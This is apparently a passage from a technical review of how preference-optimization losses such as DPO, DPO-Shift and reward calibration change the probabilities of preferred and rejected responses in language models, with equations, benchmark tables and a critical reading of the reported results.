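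The Llama schedule is the more striking one for displacement. UltraFeedback has about 60,000 pairs, so two epochs in batches of 256 make roughly 470 updates, and all but the first 60 would have used negative learning alone. Wang and colleagues chose checkpoints on validation data, so the model they evaluated may come from earlier in the run. If it came from the end, nothing held up the probability of the preferred responses for most of its training, and it still beat standard DPO.

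The win rates may overstate the method's benefit. Wang and colleagues did not correct them for the judge's preference for long answers, and a long phase of lowering the probability of rejected answers could well change answer length.

### Scaling down the rejected term

DPO-Shift, the method of Yang and colleagues, keeps both parts throughout but multiplies the rejected response's implied reward by a number f between zero and one:

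L = −log σ( β log[π(y+|x)/π_ref(y+|x)] − f β log[π(y−|x)/π_ref(y−|x)] )

The parameter gradient is the same as DPO's, except that f multiplies the rejected response's gradient and the common weight uses the new margin. To first order, the preferred response loses probability only when f⟨g+, g−⟩ exceeds ‖g+‖². In the two-parameter example, the inner product is 1.5 and ‖g+‖² is 1, so f would have to be below 0.67 to stop the fall. At f = 0.95, the preferred response's log-probability would fall by 0.43, only slightly less than the original 0.5.

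A value of f close to one can still matter over a long run. DPO's loss does not change when both log-probabilities fall by the same amount, but with DPO-Shift, a common fall of d changes the margin by −β(1−f)d. If β = 0.1, f = 0.95 and both log-probabilities fall by 100, the margin shrinks by 0.5 and the loss goes up. The loss therefore penalizes a common fall, weakly at first and more strongly as the fall grows.

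When f is above one, the sign reverses and the loss decreases when the probabilities of both answers fall together. Standard DPO is exactly at the boundary, f = 1. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3-8B with f = 1.05, which strengthens the rejected term by 5%, and the model soon produced unreadable text. This is good evidence that the rejected term can cause a collapse.

### The price in the margin

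Yang and colleagues compare one step of DPO-Shift with one step of DPO from the same parameters. In the notation used for gradient entanglement, the preferred response's log-probability ends higher under DPO-Shift by

C(1−f)⟨g+, g−⟩

and the gap between the two log-probabilities ends smaller by

C(1−f)( ‖g−‖² − ⟨g+, g−⟩ )

Both effects grow as f moves away from one. If the gradients overlap, a smaller f gives the preferred response more probability. If ‖g−‖² is also larger than the overlap, a smaller f makes the model worse at separating the pair. The proof uses the same weight 1−a for both losses. The weights are exactly equal at the start of training, when both margins are zero, and approximately equal afterwards.

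They measured these terms for Llama 3-8B after SFT, on UltraFeedback's test pairs. The inner product was positive for 71.4% of the pairs, and the term in the second expression favoured DPO for 81.7%. Scaling down the rejected term should therefore help the preferred response in most pairs. In more than a quarter of all pairs, however, the gradients point in opposing directions, so the push against the rejected answer was raising the probability of the preferred one.

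The SFT model is also the reference, so the weight in the quantity Yang and colleagues measured is one half, and the average inner product comes to about 1.0 × 10^9. The average of ‖g−‖² is then about 5.2 × 10^9. They do not report ‖g+‖², but if the preferred responses' gradients are similar in length to the rejected responses' gradients, its average is well above the average inner product, and the typical preferred response should gain probability in the first step. Jian and colleagues saw such an early rise, followed by a decline, in their Qwen run.

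### What DPO-Shift did to probability and quality

Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B for one epoch, using values of f from 0.5 to 0.99. With smaller values of f, the preferred responses in test pairs kept more of their probability, but the model's implied reward ranked fewer pairs correctly. With f between 0.9 and 0.99, ranking accuracy stayed close to DPO's, and the preferred responses were clearly more likely than under DPO.

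They also report perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Lower values mean better prediction. On UltraFeedback's preferred test responses, perplexity was 4.475 with f = 0.95 and 18.996 with DPO. The average log-probability per token was therefore about 1.4 units higher with f = 0.95, which adds up to nearly 300 units for a 200-token answer. Weakening the rejected term by 5% prevented a large part of the fall, as expected from the argument about common falls.

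Quality did not follow. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions whose answers a judge model, here GPT-4o, grades from 1 to 10.

| Training | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.513 | 6.875 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.5 | 6.118 | 6.150 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.7 | 6.500 | 6.581 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.8 | 6.731 | 6.869 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.9 | 6.738 | 6.725 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 6.444 | 6.875 |
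| DPO-Shift, f rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.519 | 7.044 |
| DPO-Shift, f falling from 1 to 0.95 | 6.606 | 6.944 |

Yang and colleagues tried 16 settings on each model. Seven beat DPO on Llama and three on Qwen. Most of the differences near f = 1 look like noise. Llama scored 6.738 at f = 0.9, 6.444 at 0.95 and 6.513 with DPO, and there is no obvious reason why the true effect would drop and recover over such a short range. The lower scores at small f are more convincing, because every value from 0.5 to 0.65 scored 0.2 to 0.7 points below DPO on both models. These settings kept the preferred responses most probable.

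DPO-Shift did better in a second evaluation, in which a Llama 3.3 70B judge compared its answers with DPO's on 2,000 questions. DPO-Shift won consistently when f was close to one. But the judge also saw the dataset's reference answer and was told to consider which answer was closer to it in meaning. That criterion favors models that stay near the reference answers, which is what DPO-Shift is designed to do. Yang and colleagues add that DPO's answers were generally longer and less meaningful. That would be a real advantage for DPO-Shift if it holds up, but they give no count.

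### One pair of weights for every loss

DPO-Shift changes the balance between two gradients, and so do many other preference losses. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, put them in a common form. Whatever the loss, if it depends only on the two log-probabilities, each update moves the parameters along

w+ g+ − w− g−

The gradients g+ and g− depend on the model and the data, while the choice of loss affects only the weights w+ and w−. Chen and colleagues call this the incentive-score decomposition, where the weights are the incentives and the gradients are the scores.

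| Loss | Weight w+ | Weight w− |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | β(1−a) | β(1−a) |
| CPO | β(1−a) + λ | β(1−a) |
| SimPO | β(1−a) divided by the length of y+ | β(1−a) divided by the length of y− |
| DIL-BCE | σ(−log x1) | σ(log x2) |

Here a is the sigmoid of each loss's own margin, and x1 and x2 are again the ratios of the model's probabilities to the reference model's. CPO's extra λ comes from an SFT term like the one Razin and colleagues added in their refusal experiment. SimPO divides each log-probability by the answer's length. DPO-Shift fits the same form, with w− equal to f times w+.

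DIL-BCE, which comes from work on imitation learning, weights each answer separately. If both answers have fallen to e^−5 of their reference probability, DPO still gives them equal weight, while DIL-BCE gives the preferred answer a weight of 0.993 and the rejected one 0.007. The pull on the preferred answer grows as its probability falls, and the push against the rejected answer fades as its probability falls. On Mistral-7B, Chen and colleagues found that preferred responses stayed more probable with DIL-BCE than with DPO, although both losses widened the gap between preferred and rejected responses.

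### The disentanglement band

The decomposition gives a condition for the outcome that DPO is meant to produce, where the preferred answer does not fall and the rejected one does not rise. Let r = w+/w− and let ρ be the cosine between g+ and g−, assumed positive. By Yuan and colleagues' condition for weighted losses, the preferred answer does not fall as long as w+‖g+‖² is at least w−⟨g+, g−⟩. Likewise, the rejected answer does not rise as long as w−‖g−‖² is at least w+⟨g+, g−⟩. Together these give

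ρ‖g−‖/‖g+‖ ≤ r ≤ ‖g−‖/(ρ‖g+‖)

Chen and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. Both answers lose probability below it and gain probability above it. The range narrows as the gradients become more similar and disappears when they point the same way.

In the two-parameter example, the band runs from 1.5 to 2.17. DPO's ratio is always one, which is below the band, so both answers become less likely. With w+ = 3 and w− = 1, the ratio is 3, which is above the band, so both become more likely. A method with too strong an SFT term can therefore fail by making the rejected answers more likely too, as CPO did in some of Chen and colleagues' runs.

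They aim for r = ‖g−‖/‖g+‖, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale, because it leaves the most room for error on either side. Then w+‖g+‖ equals w−‖g−‖, so the two pushes have equal length, and the preferred answer's change is proportional to ‖g+‖²(1−ρ), which cannot be negative. This rule for setting the weights applies the earlier observation that a preferred answer can fall only if the rejected answer's gradient is longer.

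Chen and colleagues say that the drag of one gradient on the other explains the squeezing effect. It explains the fall of the preferred answer, but squeezing concerns which other tokens gain, and the band does not mention them. Unequal weights do affect squeezing, however. At a context that both answers share, the combined push on the logits is

−(w+ − w−) p + w+ e_y+ − w− e_y−

With equal weights, the first term vanishes. When w+ is larger, this term lowers every logit in proportion to its token's probability, so the most likely token is pushed down the most. This is the flattening effect of ordinary SFT, the reverse of squeezing.

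### Reward calibration

Chen and colleagues bring a loss into the band with reward calibration, which rescales the two gradients without changing the loss. If r is the current ratio and r* is the target, the method multiplies the preferred answer's gradient by √(r*/r) and divides the rejected answer's by the same number. With DPO, when the rejected gradient is four times as long as the preferred one, this doubles the pull toward the preferred answer and halves the push against the rejected one.

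Measuring the full gradients at each step would take a lot of computation, so the method estimates their lengths from the output layer, or from the last trainable layers when training only small added modules. On Mistral-7B, the band estimated this way was similar to the one computed from all the parameters. The method also smooths the ratios over many steps, so pairs may be in the band on average while individual pairs are not. The extra computation took about 0.4 hours on an 11-hour Mistral run.

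On Pythia-2.8B, plain DPO often lowered the probability of both answers. With calibration, the preferred answer's probability more often held steady while the rejected answer's fell, usually after a short initial period. Chen and colleagues plot the log-probabilities but do not report the size of the remaining fall. The direction of the change supports the claim that the balance of the gradients causes displacement.

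The effect on quality is harder to interpret. The table gives their scores for DPO without and with calibration. MMLU-Pro and ARC test knowledge with multiple-choice questions, BBH and MuSR test reasoning in words, GSM8K tests school mathematics, and MATH tests competition mathematics.

| Benchmark | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 11.66 → 30.31 | 44.32 → 44.79 |
| BBH | 29.12 → 44.83 | 55.74 → 55.76 |
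| MuSR | 41.53 → 41.67 | 42.06 → 42.72 |
| ARC | 22.70 → 60.92 | 67.49 → 67.32 |
| MATH | 2.93 → 2.70 | 24.47 → 25.35 |
| GSM8K | 37.60 → 38.21 | 34.72 → 35.71 |
| Average | 24.26 → 36.44 | 44.80 → 45.28 |

The 12-point gain on Mistral is probably not real. The uncalibrated DPO model scored 22.70 on ARC, about what guessing among four options would give, and its MMLU-Pro score is also close to chance. The model trained with DDRO, another loss in the same comparison, got the same scores on MMLU-Pro, BBH and ARC to two decimals. But the DDRO model solved none of the GSM8K problems, as a collapsed model would, while the DPO model solved 37.6%, about as many as the models that had not collapsed. A mistake in the evaluation seems more likely than a model that can do arithmetic but only guesses at school science questions.

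All the other Mistral runs, with and without calibration, averaged between 35.86 and 36.44. Chen and colleagues interpret this as calibration doing no harm to strong models. Another possible explanation is the low learning rate, which was 3 × 10^−7 for Mistral and 5 × 10^−7 for Qwen, though both runs trained only small added modules. The rate for Pythia-2.8B was 10^−4. Mistral and Qwen may have changed so little that there was hardly any displacement to correct.

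Pythia-2.8B is therefore the better test, and calibration helped there. DPO's average over four benchmarks rose from 26.91 to between 28.43 and 28.95, depending on the amount of smoothing. On AlpacaEval 2, calibrated DPO won 70.56% of its comparisons with the baseline, according to a judge that corrected for length. Calibrated DIL-BCE won only 51.43%, roughly a tie, but DIL-BCE already gives more weight to a preferred answer when its probability falls. One would expect this pattern if calibration works by preventing displacement. The Qwen results fit this explanation less well, since the largest gain there, 1.33 points, went to DIL-BCE.

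### Does a more probable preferred answer mean a better model?

The results are more consistent for probability than for answer quality. Weakening the rejected term kept the preferred answers more likely in every experiment that measured their probability, and strengthening it by 5% led to collapse. But the models that kept the preferred answers most likely were seldom the best. On MT-Bench, SFT alone scored lowest, followed by DPO-Shift with f = 0.5. DPO scored higher than both, although it let the probability of the preferred answers fall much further. In Chen and colleagues' Pythia experiment, however, a better-balanced DPO run gave clearly better answers.

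Both can be true if the harm depends on how far the preferred answers' probability falls and which responses gain it. At a high learning rate, as in the Pythia run, a large uncontrolled fall can damage the model, and preventing it helps. When the fall is milder, the model learns something from the rejected term that it doesn't learn from the preferred responses alone, so weakening that term a lot does more harm than good. The displacement may also be benign on most chat prompts, as Razin and colleagues suspect.

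Razin and colleagues expected nearly any displacement to do harm in mathematics. Across the seven losses that Chen and colleagues tested on Qwen2.5-7B, calibration changed the GSM8K score by between −0.8 and +1.7 points, with a standard error of about 1.3 on each score. The changes on MATH were smaller than one point, with a standard error of about 3. But Chen and colleagues trained these models on general chat data, so the results are weak evidence about training on pairs of worked solutions.

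Wang and colleagues did train on mathematics, but with GRPO instead of DPO. They multiplied the negative part of the loss by a factor chosen on validation data. For Qwen3-0.6B on competition problems, the best factor weakened it by 10%. For a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model handling simulated customer service, the best rule strengthened it as more of the sampled attempts succeeded, by up to 80%. Both beat ordinary GRPO on the test questions, so neither weakening nor strengthening is right for every task.

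In their third GRPO setting, on function calling, the selected schedule also scored higher than the baseline, even though it never lowered the negative part by more than 0.1%, a change too small to matter in 58 updates. Some of the improvement in these comparisons must therefore come from run-to-run variation or from choosing the best of several schedules. The same could be true of the small gains for DPO-Shift and reward calibration, though probably not of cDPO's gain of more than 11 points on Qwen3-1.7B.
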